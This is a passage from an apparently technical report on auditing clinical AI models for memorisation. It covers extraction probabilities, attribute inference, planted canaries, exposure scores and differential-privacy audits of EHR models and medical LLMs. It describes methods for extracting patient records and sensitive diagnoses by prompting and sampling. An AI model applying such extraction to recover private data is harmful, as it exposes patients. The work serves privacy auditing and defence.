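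The product shrinks quickly. If the model gives each of 100 tokens a probability of 0.7, the whole suffix has a probability of about 3 in $10^{16}$. At 0.99 per token, the probability is about 0.37.

An attacker can draw many continuations from the same prompt. The chance that at least one of $n$ draws matches the suffix is $1-(1-q)^n$, so a 90% chance requires

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.1}{\ln(1-q)}.$$

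Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, proposed measuring extraction this way, by asking how many draws an attacker would need. For a suffix of 100 tokens:

| Probability of each token | Probability of the whole suffix | Draws for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3 in $10^{16}$ | 7 × $10^{15}$ |
| 0.9 | 0.000027 | 87,000 |
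| 0.933 | 0.001 | 2,300 |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 6 |

At a thousand draws per second, the first row would take more than 200,000 years. A model can therefore predict each event in a patient's record quite well and still have no realistic chance of reproducing the whole record. In practice the probabilities vary from token to token, and one surprising event can make extraction much harder, because a single token with a probability of 0.001 lowers $q$ about as much as 66 tokens at 0.9.

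Greedy decoding can miss suffixes that sampling would find. Hayes and colleagues took 10,000 emails from the training data of Pythia 2.8B, a language model, and used the first 50 tokens of each as a prompt. Greedy decoding reproduced the next 50 tokens for 1.3% of the emails, but with enough draws, sampling could reproduce them for up to 9.04%. In an example from a larger Pythia model, the true token at one position was only the second most probable, so greedy decoding chose the wrong token and its output diverged from the true suffix. Sampling would have produced the whole suffix 16.2% of the time.

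Some matches might occur by chance with so many draws, so Hayes and colleagues also ran the test on emails from another collection that the model had not trained on. With 500,000 draws per email, 4.4% of the training emails had at least a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 0.3% of the unseen ones. The two collections are of different kinds, so this comparison is less controlled than one between patients from the same hospital who were randomly split into training and unseen groups.

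Requiring an exact match also understates the risk. If the model writes "glucose, decile 9" where the record has decile 10 and gets everything else right, an attacker learns almost as much as from a perfect copy. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) found that counting near matches raised the share of extractable Wikipedia passages from 1.42% to 2.57%.

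An attacker who draws 2,300 continuations to find a suffix with a probability of 0.001 still has to recognise the right one. Hayes and colleagues note that attackers can often check a leaked phone or credit card number elsewhere. The former employer would have no such way to check 2,300 plausible medical histories. Continuations that appear more than once are better candidates, but the model may also repeat a routine sequence that isn't any particular patient's record.

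A model's weights can reveal memorisation that nobody could exploit by prompting. Cooper and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B, with a later book by the same author. About 68.5% of the novel lay in passages that the model gave a higher probability than any original passage in the later book. Only 12.3% lay in passages that an attacker could expect to extract word for word within 100,000 attempts.

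### How closely EHRMamba2 follows a real record

Tonekaboni and colleagues tested extraction from EHRMamba2 using prompts for 3,000 training patients. The prompts ranged from an empty prompt to the first 50 codes of the patient's record. For each prompt, they sampled hundreds of continuations and compared the next 100 generated codes with the patient's actual codes.

They used embeddings from Med-BERT to measure how different two codes are in meaning, rather than requiring exact matches, because giving a similar antibiotic is a smaller error than giving a painkiller. Each pair of codes gets a penalty that is larger if the codes differ more in meaning or lie further apart in time. The distance between two sequences is the smallest total penalty over all the ways to pair up their codes. In a test on an invented patient with a urinary infection that led to sepsis, replacing a drug with a similar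 one changed the distance less than replacing it with an irrelevant one.

Longer prompts brought the continuations closer to the real records on average, but the results varied greatly between patients. The closest matches were short stretches of common codes, mostly routine laboratory tests with normal results, so an attacker would learn little from them. The model also generated rare codes less often than they occur in the training data.

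Tonekaboni and colleagues conclude that the model is more likely to recreate a patient's record when the attacker supplies more of it. But they measured distances only for training patients. A longer history also helps a model predict the future of a patient who was not in its training data, so without a comparison to held-out patients, the result could come entirely from ordinary prediction.

### Predicting sensitive diagnoses

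Tonekaboni and colleagues next tested whether the model would reveal diagnoses they had marked as sensitive. They removed codes directly related to the diagnosis from the prompt, sampled continuations and recorded how often the diagnosis appeared. AUROC here compares patients with and without the diagnosis.

| Prompt | Infectious disease | Substance abuse | Mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age only | 0.548 | 0.622 | 0.604 |
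| First 10 codes | 0.672 | 0.706 | 0.669 |
| First 20 codes | 0.697 | 0.719 | 0.681 |
| First 50 codes | 0.742 | 0.751 | 0.724 |

They also flagged every patient for whom the diagnosis appeared in more than 30% of continuations. Given only age, the test flagged nobody. Given 50 codes, it flagged 23 patients for infectious disease (about 41% correctly), 162 for substance abuse (about 58%) and 202 for mental health (about 72%). It found only 2% to 11% of the patients who had each kind of diagnosis.

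These figures measure how well the model predicts diagnoses, whether it memorised them or inferred them from the codes it was given. Fifty codes can include drugs, test results and other illnesses that make a diagnosis more likely. Tonekaboni and colleagues did not report the same scores for held-out patients, so nobody can tell how much of the 0.742 for infectious disease, if any, comes from memorisation.

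Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, give a reason to expect that most of it does not. They compared attacks on a model with imputation, which means filling in a missing value from patterns in other people's records. In one experiment, the attacker tried to pick out Hispanic patients in hospital data from Texas. These are the shares of correct answers among the attacker's 100 most confident guesses:

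| Method | With 5,000 other records | With 50 other records |
|---|---|---|
| Imputation, without the model | 62% | 24% |
| Attack using the model's outputs | 60% | 33% |
| Attack using the weights | 64% | 50% |

The model's outputs helped only when the attacker had few other records. They helped because the model had learned patterns in the population, and the risk was much the same for people outside the training data. The former employer could similarly use a clinical model's medical knowledge to make a better guess about the invented patient's drinking. That might harm her, but it isn't attribute disclosure in the sense used here, and deleting her record before training would not prevent it.

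Marzyeh Ghassemi, who co-wrote the audit, argues in MIT News' *MIT scientists investigate memorization risk in the age of clinical AI* that an attacker who must already know a dozen laboratory results has little reason to attack a model for more. The argument is persuasive if the attacker is the former employer, but less so if it is an insurer or another hospital, which might lawfully hold dozens of a patient's codes without knowing about an HIV diagnosis made elsewhere.

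### Two flagged patients

Tonekaboni and colleagues examined individual prompts to separate reasonable inferences from suspicious ones. When one patient's prompt included a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell, more than 30% of the continuations included an HIV diagnosis. The researchers considered this a sensible inference because low counts are common in people with HIV.

The researchers were more concerned about a 48-year-old with a history of falls who was transferred to the emergency department and discharged soon afterwards. Alcohol abuse appeared in 31% of the continuations, although the prompt contained no clear sign of it. They counted this as a failure of the test and marked the case for further investigation.

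The case is weak evidence of memorisation. Alcohol is a common cause of falls in middle age, so a model might have learned the link from many other patients. The 31% is also only just above the threshold, and with 100 continuations it would have a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points. An auditor could test for memorisation by training several models without this patient and checking whether they also produce the diagnosis about 31% of the time.

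### Changing the patient's age

Tonekaboni and colleagues investigated flagged prompts by changing one identifying detail (the patient's age, for EHRMamba2) and keeping the rest the same. They reasoned that if the model then stopped predicting the sensitive diagnosis, it had associated the diagnosis with that particular person.

The first test of the method used a toy model with a built-in rule that any sequence starting with the digits 0 and 1 led to the rare digit 9. Changing the first digit reduced the share of generated sequences containing a 9 from 100% to about 2.4%. The method can therefore detect memorisation that depends on the detail it changes.

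EHRMamba2 presents one case of hepatitis C and one of alcohol abuse in which the prediction changed little when the researchers changed the patient's age slightly. The model predicted alcohol abuse less often when they made the patient much older. They interpret both predictions as reflecting general patterns that the model learned from many patients.

That interpretation is plausible, but the test cannot establish it. If the other codes in the prompt are enough to identify the patient, a model that has memorised the record may produce the diagnosis whatever age the prompt gives. The toy model could not reveal this weakness because its rule depended on the digit that the researchers changed.

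A changed prediction is equally hard to interpret. Many illnesses become more or less common with age, so even a model that has memorised nobody should sometimes change its prediction when the age changes. The paper is also inconsistent on this point, because its main text treats a diagnosis that disappears as a sign of memorisation, while its appendix treats one that persists as the sign.

The strongest evidence of memorisation would be a sharp peak in the model's predictions at the patient's true age. If the model often predicted alcohol abuse at 48 but rarely at 47 or 49, general medical knowledge could hardly explain it. Running the test on held-out patients would show how often such peaks occur by chance.

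### Rare codes and patients over 85

By Feldman's argument, models may need to memorise some patients with rare codes. Tonekaboni and colleagues therefore prompted EHRMamba2 with a patient's age and a diagnosis or procedure that appears only once in the training data, then looked for sensitive diagnoses in the continuations.

Two codes gave worrying results, one for dependence on sedatives or similar drugs and the other for a mild manic episode. But both codes already belong to the sensitive categories the test checked for, so an attacker who enters a code for sedative dependence learns little when the model predicts substance abuse.

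Held-out patients are of limited use here because few, if any, will have a code that occurs only once in the training data. The auditor would have to compare models trained with and without the patient who has that code.

The researchers also repeated the sensitive-diagnosis test on patients over 85. The AUROC stayed between 0.465 and 0.566, and no prompt produced a sensitive diagnosis in more than 30% of continuations. This is somewhat reassuring, but the test had little chance of finding a problem. With 50 codes, only 0.6% of these patients had a substance abuse diagnosis and 1.2% had an infectious disease from the list. Across all ages, the test flagged just 23 patients for infectious disease, so only about one would be expected to come from a group making up 5% of patients.

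### Reconstruction in training and held-out patients

Stibbe and colleagues made the missing comparison in their audit. They chose 3,000 training patients and 3,000 held-out patients with at least 500 tokens each, and had the model generate tokens 401 to 500 of every record by greedy decoding. The prompt always ended at token 400, but its length varied. Because the target stayed the same, any change in accuracy came from the amount of context.

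Longer prompts improved the reconstruction in both groups. With 320 to 400 tokens of context, the model recovered 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points more tokens for training patients than for the other group, both at the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss and at the final one. Most of the benefit of a longer prompt therefore came from better prediction rather than memorisation, which is probably also true of the trajectory test on EHRMamba2.

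As with membership attacks, a small average difference between training and held-out patients could hide a few badly exposed patients. Suppose a model recovers 40% of a typical patient's tokens without memorisation, but reproduces every token for 1% of training patients. Those patients would raise the training average by only 0.6 percentage points. To detect them, an auditor would need to check whether exceptionally accurate reconstructions are more common among training patients than among held-out patients.

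The test can detect extreme memorisation. Stibbe, Ramnarayan and Faisal (2026), in *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs*, applied it to a model they had deliberately overfitted to 1,000 patients. With enough context, the model reconstructed the training records almost perfectly, while accuracy on held-out patients stayed low and improved only slightly. This result doesn't show how well the test would detect milder memorisation, or memorisation of a few patients among 228,508.

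The test could miss such cases for several reasons. Greedy decoding can pick one wrong token and never return to the true record, even if the model gives the whole suffix a substantial probability. If the scoring compares tokens position by position, an extra time-gap token would shift everything after it, and correct events would count as errors. The 500-token minimum also excludes most patients, because only 406 of the 1,000 in the overfitted model's training set had records that long.

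Stibbe and colleagues have the weights, so they could avoid the problems with decoding by calculating the exact probability of tokens 401 to 500 for every patient with a long enough record. They could then count how many training patients pass a threshold that only one held-out patient in a thousand passes. If 90,000 training patients were eligible, about 90 should pass by chance. If 300 passed, the model would probably have memorised something about roughly 210 of them, though the researchers could not tell which ones from the count alone.

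### Trying to extract a depression diagnosis

Stibbe and colleagues also tested whether the opening of a patient's record could lead the model to reveal a diagnosis of depression. They chose 300 training patients and 300 held-out patients with the diagnosis. Each prompt was just long enough to be unique, as described earlier, and never contained the depression token. For each patient, they sampled 20 continuations of up to 1,000 tokens, stopping early if the model produced the diagnosis or ended the record.

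They repeated the test at the best checkpoint on patients without depression, matched on the length of their prompts and roughly on the length of their records. These are the shares of continuations that contained the diagnosis:

| Patients | Training | Held-out | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With depression, early checkpoint | 15.5% | 14.9% | +0.6 |
| With depression, best checkpoint | 16.4% | 16.8% | −0.5 |
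| With depression, final checkpoint | 16.0% | 17.4% | −1.5 |
| Without depression, best checkpoint | 11.0% | 12.0% | −1.0 |

The model produced the diagnosis more often for patients who had it, so even these short openings contain some relevant information. But the difference was about as large for held-out patients (4.9 percentage points) as for training patients (5.4 points, 16.4% against 11.0%). An auditor who tested only training patients might have mistaken this difference for a leak.

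The test shows no sign of disclosure on average, but it could miss a few exposed patients. At the best checkpoint, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −2.6 to +1.6 percentage points. If the model always revealed the diagnosis for 3 of the 300 training patients, the training figure would rise by only about 0.8 points, which is within that interval.

The attack was also difficult. Stibbe and colleagues kept the prompts short to exclude clinical clues such as antidepressants. That makes a positive result easier to interpret, but it leaves little in the prompt to distinguish the patient from others. The depression token may come hundreds of tokens later, and to reach it along the patient's actual path, the model would have to generate every event in between. If it gave each of 300 intervening tokens a probability of 0.9, it would reproduce them all about twice in $10^{14}$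 attempts. The model might therefore have memorised that depression follows a certain run of events in one patient's record, yet never generate that run.

For about a third of the patients with depression, the diagnosis first appears after position 1,000, so with short prompts and a limit of 1,000 new tokens, generation stopped before reaching most of these diagnoses. Depression is also common, and its token appears in about 12% of records. Stibbe and colleagues chose it to make extraction more feasible, but a model can more easily predict a common diagnosis than a very rare one without memorising it from one patient's record.

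A more sensitive test would give the model each patient's true record of all the events before the diagnosis and directly calculate the probability of the depression token. The prompts would contain many clinical clues, but a comparison with held-out patients would show how much of that probability the clues explain. The test would represent a stronger attacker, who knows almost everything in the record except the diagnosis.

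## Random labels planted in the training data

Memorisation is difficult to test with a depression diagnosis because a model can often predict the diagnosis from the rest of the record. An auditor who controls the training data can avoid this by planting a canary, a piece of random information that nothing else in the data helps to predict. A model that never trained on the canary can recover it only by chance, so a model that recovers canaries more often than that has memorised something about them.

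Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) introduced the method in *The Secret Sharer*. They added one sentence containing a social security number to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small language model on the result, taking the usual precaution of stopping before the model overfitted. When they entered the sentence up to the first few digits of the number, the model completed the number.

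### Measuring exposure

Suppose an auditor adds a random four-digit number to the end of the invented patient's record before training. Afterwards, the auditor computes the probability that the model gives to each of the 10,000 possible numbers at that point, and ranks them from most to least probable. The exposure of the true number is

$$\text{exposure}=\log_2|R|-\log_2(\text{rank}),$$

where $|R|$ is the number of candidates.

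| Rank of the true number | Exposure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13.3 |
| 5 | 11.0 |
| 100 | 6.6 |
| 5,000 | 1.0 |

Without memorisation, every rank is equally likely and the median exposure is about 1. The true number would rank in the top five by chance about once in 2,000 tries.

A canary with high exposure may still be hard for an attacker to extract. Carlini and colleagues planted the phrase "The random number is 281265017", and the trained model ranked it first among a billion candidates, for an exposure of about 30. But the model's most probable next digit after "The random number is" was 0, so greedy decoding from that prompt would have got the first digit wrong.

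Developers can use canaries to check a model before release. Carlini and colleagues tested Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails, by planting random phrases as canaries between 1 and 10,000 times among a billion or more word sequences. The rarest phrases had negligible exposure. Those planted 10,000 times had an exposure of about 10, which puts them in the top thousandth of candidates but far from first.

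### A or B for every patient

Stibbe and colleagues adapted this idea to patient event sequences. They trained a second copy of their clinical model on the same 228,508 patients, after adding one of two new tokens, A or B, to each record just before its end token. They assigned these labels at random, half A and half B, so no diagnosis or drug could help predict them. They also labelled the held-out patients, but never trained the model on those records.

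To test a patient, the auditor gives the model the record up to the label and compares the probabilities of the two tokens. The memorisation score is

$$\mu=2\cdot\frac{p_\theta(\text{patient's own label})}{p_\theta(A)+p_\theta(B)}-1.$$

Suppose the invented patient's label is A, and the model gives A a probability of 0.54 and B a probability of 0.42. The fraction is 0.54/0.96 = 0.5625, so her score is 0.125. If her label had been B, the same output would have given −0.125. A score of 1 means certainty about the right label, 0 means no preference and −1 means certainty about the wrong one.

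A high score for one patient may be luck, since a model that leans strongly towards a random label will be right half the time. Stibbe and colleagues therefore compare the two ends of the distribution:

$$\tau(\gamma)=\text{share of patients with }\mu>\gamma\;-\;\text{share with }\mu<-\gamma.$$

Without memorisation, the two shares should be about equal and $\tau$ should be close to zero.

The results include those for the model that Stibbe and colleagues deliberately overfitted to 1,000 patients. AUROC here is the probability that the model favours A more strongly for a random patient labelled A than for a random patient labelled B.

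| Checkpoint | AUROC, training | AUROC, held-out | Training patients above +0.1 / below −0.1 | Above +0.5 / below −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.512 | 0.503 | 39,631 / 37,508 | 0 / 0 |
| Best | 0.549 | 0.500 | 30,529 / 22,311 | 1 / 1 |
| Final | 0.548 | 0.498 | 32,017 / 23,952 | 0 / 1 |
| Overfitted to 1,000 patients | 1.000 | 0.500 | 991 / 4 | 979 / 2 |

At the best checkpoint, $\tau(0.1)$ is (30,529 − 22,311)/228,508, or 0.036, which is too large to be due to chance. If the 52,840 patients with scores beyond ±0.1 were equally likely to fall on either side, the larger group would rarely exceed half of them by more than about 230, but it exceeds half by 4,109. Among held-out patients, the counts were 3,354 and 3,224, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model has therefore retained some information about which patients had which labels.

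The trace is too weak to reveal any one patient's label reliably. Among training patients with scores beyond ±0.1, the more probable label was correct 58% of the time. Of 228,508 patients, only one scored above 0.5 and one below −0.5.

The model seems to have retained a little about the labels of many patients rather than memorising the labels of a few. If perfectly memorised labels for 0.8% of patients accounted for the mean score of 0.008, about 1,830 patients would have scores near 1, and these counts show no sign of such a group.

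### What the overfitted model adds

The overfitted model shows that the audit can detect strong memorisation, and why the subtraction in $\tau$ matters. About 81% of held-out patients had scores beyond ±0.5 in this model, but these were split almost evenly between right (11,536) and wrong (11,588). An auditor who looked only at the model's confidence would have concluded that it had memorised thousands of patients it never trained on.

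Repetition probably doesn't explain most of the difference between the two models. If every batch was full, the overfitted model made about 1,100 passes over its data, and the full-scale model had made about 500 by its best checkpoint. But the overfitted model had only 1/228 as many patients to store, which fits the earlier estimate of how much a model's parameters can hold.

The control leaves the range between 1,000 and 228,508 patients untested, so it doesn't show how many patients a hospital would need before the labels became hard to recover. Stibbe and colleagues propose varying model size, the number of patients and the length of training to find out.

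The last two checkpoints also do not prove that memorisation levels off. By step 500,000, the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the parameters, had fallen to a tenth of its peak. Further training at a higher rate might have raised the scores.

### Labels compared with real diagnoses

A label with two possible values is useful for counting over many patients but not very informative about one. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) calculates how hard a secret must be to guess before differential privacy, a mathematical limit on one record's influence, guarantees that it can't be extracted. At a strict setting (ε = 1), a secret needs about 8 bits to keep the success rate of a single guess below 1%. An attacker can guess a one-bit label correctly half the time without any model, so recovering one patient's label is not evidence of extraction.

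A longer canary would make individual results more informative, but four digits would still be too few for a cohort of this size. Even without memorisation, about 23 of the 228,508 patients would have their true number ranked first by chance. With a nine-digit number, a single first place would be convincing evidence of memorisation.

A model can predict a random label only by memorising it. Many diagnoses can be predicted from other codes in the record, so the model gains less from memorising them. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this difference by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on bank customers' questions. Each canary required the model to include a four-digit code in its answer. When the question also contained the code, the model learned to copy it, and median exposure, measured with the code hidden, stayed below 1.2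 even after 64 appearances. When the question did not contain the code, median exposure reached the maximum of 13.3 within 16 appearances.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also tested disguised codes. When they gave a screenshot-reading model the code in binary, exposure was generally between the two extremes. A depression diagnosis preceded by an antidepressant resembles the disguised code because the model can infer it from something else in the record, so the label audit probably overstates how well a model retains such diagnoses. A rare diagnosis is more like the random label if nothing earlier in the record suggests it. The comparison with clinical models is loose, however, because the study fine-tuned extensively trained models and computed the loss only on the answers.

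Because the label comes last, the model can use everything before it, up to 2,048 tokens, to recognise the patient. An attacker looking for a diagnosis in the middle of a record would have less preceding text to use. However, the label appears only once per record, while a hospital may code a chronic illness at every admission. Training would then reinforce the link between patient and diagnosis many times in each pass, so the label audit could understate how well the model retains that link.

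How strongly a model memorises one canary also depends on the other canaries in the training data. When Schwarzschild and colleagues planted every canary four times, median exposure was 3.4. When they planted some more often, the canaries that still appeared four times reached the maximum exposure. Stibbe and colleagues gave every patient exactly one label, so repeating some labels might have raised the scores even for the unrepeated ones.

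In *Secrets Everywhere*, Kouam, Boyadzhiev and Rieck (2026) audited models that predict where a person will go next, a task much like predicting a patient's next event. They planted a random route, the canary, in the training data and also scored real people's routes against those of others with similar habits. The canary's exposure was near the low end of the real routes' scores for one model and well above most of them for two others, so it was a poor guide to the exposure of real routes.

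Kouam and colleagues also found that people with regular, repetitive movements were memorised most. The nearest medical equivalent might be a patient who comes in for dialysis three times a week. But regular routes are also easier to predict, and comparing them with similar people's routes may not fully remove that effect.

In their paper on synthetic records, Stibbe and colleagues accept that canaries cannot replace reconstruction tests. Almost every label score in the overfitted model is close to 1, so that model cannot show whether patients with higher scores are also easier to reconstruct. Nobody has yet compared label scores with ease of reconstruction, patient by patient, in the full-scale model.

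The audit tests a copy of the model trained with the planted labels, rather than the model a hospital would release. The copy had nearly the same loss as the original, and its average AUROC on five clinical prediction tasks was 0.815, compared with 0.817 for the original. It is reasonable to expect similar memorisation in the two models, but the audit cannot establish it. The audit also cannot test a model that somebody else has already trained.

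### Estimating ε from planted records

Canaries can also be used to quantify a model's privacy. A proof of differential privacy gives an upper limit on ε, while an audit with canaries gives a lower limit, because a smaller ε would rule out an attack as successful as the one observed. Ignoring δ, the small allowance for failure, a membership attack's true-positive rate can be at most $e^\varepsilon$ times its false-positive rate.

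Older audits estimated these rates by training hundreds of models. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, replaced the many runs with many canaries:

1. Toss a coin for each canary to decide whether to include it in the training data.
2. Train one model.
3. Guess from the model which canaries it trained on, skipping any that are unclear.
4. Count the correct guesses.

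If the training method satisfies ε-differential privacy, each guess is right with probability at most

$$\frac{e^\varepsilon}{1+e^\varepsilon}.$$

For ε = 1 this is 73%. Suppose an auditor makes 1,000 guesses and gets 800 right. Luck could account for some of the successes, so the auditor looks for the largest ε at which 800 or more correct guesses would occur less than 5% of the time. That value is about 1.25, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the true ε is at least that high.

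*How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2025) explains that the same calculation works when the coin chooses between two versions of a record. The A and B labels come close to this design, but their assignments are not fully independent because each label's total was fixed at half. At Stibbe and colleagues' best checkpoint, guessing the more probable label for everyone with a score beyond ±0.1 is correct 30,529 times out of 52,840, which implies an ε of at least about 0.3. In the overfitted model, 991 correct guesses out of 995 imply an ε of at least about 4.7.

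These figures are lower limits on the privacy loss for the label alone. Stibbe and colleagues trained without differential privacy, so there is no proven upper limit, and an attacker with a better method or a different target might find much more leakage. The number of guesses also limits how large an ε an audit can detect, and even 1,000 correct guesses out of 1,000 would show only that ε is at least 5.8.

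Exposure converts to the same scale. Jagielski (2023), in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*, derives

$$\varepsilon\ge\ln 2\cdot(\text{median exposure}-1),$$

before allowing for sampling error. A median exposure of 4 gives an ε of at least 2.1. If the auditor planted each canary eight times, the figure has to be divided by eight, which leaves 0.26 for a single copy. Repeated passes over the data need no such correction, because ε describes the whole training run.

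Like average attack scores, one-run audits can miss a few badly exposed patients. Keinan and colleagues illustrate this with an algorithm that picks one person at random and publishes that person's entire record. The algorithm offers no privacy, yet an auditor who has to guess about many people will do hardly better than chance. Canaries also interfere with each other, because they all change the same parameters and the auditor sees only the combined effect.

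### Better audits and audits without canaries

Steinke and colleagues' audit of an image classifier with a proven ε of 4 found a lower limit of 1.8, even though they could see the model's parameters throughout training. Much of the later work tries to narrow this gap. *Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses each canary's full score instead of reducing it to a right or wrong guess. At every training step, the auditor measures how far the update moves the model in the direction that the canary would push it. The sum over many steps closely follows a bell curve, and the distance between the curves for included and excluded canaries gives the lower limit on ε. For an image classifier with a proven ε of 8, this method found a lower limit of about 6.7, compared with 3.3 for Steinke and colleagues' method. The auditor has to see every update, so only the developer or someone working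 with them can run this test.

*Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) generates canaries with a language model set to produce unusual text, which makes them easy to memorise but still somewhat like ordinary writing. When canaries resemble the private data, people have better reason to believe that records like theirs are safe. A hospital could plant records of invented patients with unusual but believable histories.

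Some audits need no planted data. In *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run*, Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues (2026) estimate ε for a finished model using people known to have been in the training data and others known to have been left out. If the two groups differ in other ways, the auditor must first estimate how well those differences alone predict membership and correct for them. If the developer split the groups at random, the one-run calculation applies directly. Stibbe and colleagues could therefore use their held-out patients to audit their original model without planting labels.

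*Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* (Kalemaj, Melis and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to test whether a model leaks one real fact about each person. After training, a second model generates a substitute for that fact from the rest of the record. The attacker is shown either the real value or the substitute, chosen by coin toss, and has to say which it is. A hospital could try this with depression diagnoses. But if the second model predicts depression less well than the target model, the attacker may recognise the real values through the target model's better medical knowledge rather than its memory of the patients, and the audit will overstate the leak.

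The audit can also greatly underestimate how much a model leaks. Kalemaj and colleagues measured about 2 for image classifiers with a proven ε of 10, and only 2.1 to 2.5 for classifiers trained with no privacy protection. A hospital whose audit gave a figure of 2 could therefore not tell whether its model was protected.

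## Evidence from language models trained on clinical text

Language models trained on clinical text have revealed names, dates and HIV diagnoses, much more than the models trained on coded records that researchers have audited so far. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested three ways of adapting a general language model to medicine: continuing its pre-training on medical text, fine-tuning it on exam questions, and fine-tuning it on hospital records. Their paper, *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine Prevalence Characteristics and Implications*, was published in *Nature Communications* in June 2026.

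### Continued pre-training and exam questions

Li and colleagues gave each model the first 50 to 500 tokens of a training document and let it write up to 500 more by greedy decoding. In these models a token is a word or part of a word. Their main measure was the share of documents for which the output contained at least 30 consecutive tokens identical to the original. They ran the same prompts through Llama 2 7B, a general model from the family on which the medical models were built. With 50-token prompts, the shares were:

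| Medical model | Training text | Medical model's share | Llama 2 7B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron 7B | Clinical guidelines | 10.48% | 1.23% |
| Meditron 70B | Clinical guidelines | 21.78% | 1.23% |
| Meditron 7B | Abstracts of medical papers | 0.50% | 0.51% |
| Meditron 7B | Full medical papers | 0.25% | 0.18% |
| Me-LLaMA 13B | Hospital notes from MIMIC-III | 15.32% | 0.10% |

MIMIC-III is an earlier version of the MIMIC-IV database. The last row probably overstates how much the model memorised about individual patients. Hospital notes are full of standard headings, and those in MIMIC-III have placeholders instead of names. A model that has learned this layout from other patients' notes could match 30 tokens of a note it never trained on, while Llama 2 would have had little chance to learn the layout.

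Li and colleagues removed one answer option from each exam question in the training data and asked the model to supply it. After fine-tuning on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, Med-Llama-3 produced the exact missing option 15.0% of the time, compared with 6.5% for the general Llama 3. But OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B did so 14.2% of the time before any fine-tuning and 18.8% afterwards. A capable model can often guess a plausible option, so only the increase after fine-tuning is possible evidence of memorisation.

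Fine-tuning erased little of what Meditron 7B had memorised earlier. Of the guideline passages that the model reproduced before or after fine-tuning, it reproduced 62% to 87% at both stages, depending on the length of the prompt. If the same is true of patient records, a hospital that fine-tunes a published clinical model should not expect the new training to remove records the model memorised earlier.

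### Fine-tuning on Yale patients

The hospital records came from 13,000 people admitted through the emergency department of the Yale New Haven Health System between 2014 and 2024. Li and colleagues took one record per person and trained on 10,000 of them, leaving names and dates in place to see what would leak. The model learned to list diagnoses from the doctor's account of the illness and the relevant test results. After fine-tuning, Llama 3's first suggestion was correct for 54.8% of new patients, up from 48.6%.

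These are the shares of training records for which the model reproduced a long enough run of tokens:

| Model and prompt length | 30 tokens, before fine-tuning | 30 tokens, after | 50 tokens, before | 50 tokens, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, 50 tokens | 0.00% | 2.29% | 0.00% | 0.22% |
| Llama 3 8B, 500 tokens | 7.24% | 28.17% | 1.63% | 5.47% |
| Med-Llama-3 8B, 50 tokens | 0.00% | 4.63% | 0.00% | 0.63% |
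| Med-Llama-3 8B, 500 tokens | 8.82% | 30.52% | 2.41% | 5.59% |

With long prompts, both models matched 30 tokens in 7% to 9% of the records before training on any of them, presumably because clinical notes are repetitive. Fine-tuning also taught the models how Yale's doctors write, which would raise the match rate for any Yale patient. Li and colleagues used the records of 3,000 other patients from the same hospitals to select and test the models, but measured memorisation only on training patients. The rise from 7% to 28% therefore reflects both memorisation and learned style, in unknown proportions.

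The match rate rose well before the model began to overfit. For Med-Llama-3, it had increased substantially by the third or fourth pass over the data, while the loss on separate patients kept falling until the seventh. Diagnostic accuracy also peaked at the seventh pass, when the match rate was 7.5%. By the tenth pass, the match rate was 11.6% and accuracy had fallen. Stopping at the seventh pass therefore avoided some of the copying without reducing accuracy, but not the copying that had already occurred.

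### What the models reproduced

Li and colleagues found 3,192 identifying details in the fine-tuned Llama 3's outputs for the 10,000 training patients: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. They used software to find candidates and then checked by hand that each one appeared in that patient's record. An age that the model had copied from the prompt would also pass this check. Some of the names may belong to staff, since their example is the name of a doctor who signed a scan report.

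They also read 200 outputs that overlapped noticeably with the original records and found 128 sensitive details. Of these, 30 were identifying details that the software had missed, though 23 gave only the patient's sex. The other 98 fell outside the standard definition of identifying information. Many were fairly harmless, such as 32 remarks about who had supplied the medical history. But 19 concerned a history of substance abuse, and these details would have stayed in the training data even after names and dates were removed.

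Li and colleagues divide memorisation into three types. It is beneficial when a model recalls medical knowledge, such as a drug's side effects, and uninformative when the model repeats boilerplate. It is harmful when the model reproduces patients' details or quirks of a dataset, such as the missing exam options. They read 400 of the 50-token passages that Meditron had reproduced from clinical guidelines and found that 192 were the same website disclaimer. A high match rate can therefore involve little disclosure, so an auditor has to read the matches to judge how much was disclosed.

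### Linking a name to a diagnosis

An early attempt to extract patients' diagnoses from a language model mostly failed. In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) replaced the missing names in notes from MIMIC-III with randomly chosen ones. They used these notes to train BERT, an encoder that learns by filling in hidden words, and then tried to recover each named patient's conditions from the model.

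In one test, BERT completed a sentence stating that the named patient had a certain condition. It ranked the patient's true diagnoses above others with an AUROC of 0.61, but ranking diagnoses by how common they were scored 0.93. Putting the patient's name in front of every sentence in the training notes raised BERT's AUROC only to 0.62. In another test, the researchers trained a classifier on BERT's embeddings to predict which diagnoses each patient had. The classifier scored no higher with the patient's name (0.92) than without it (0.93).

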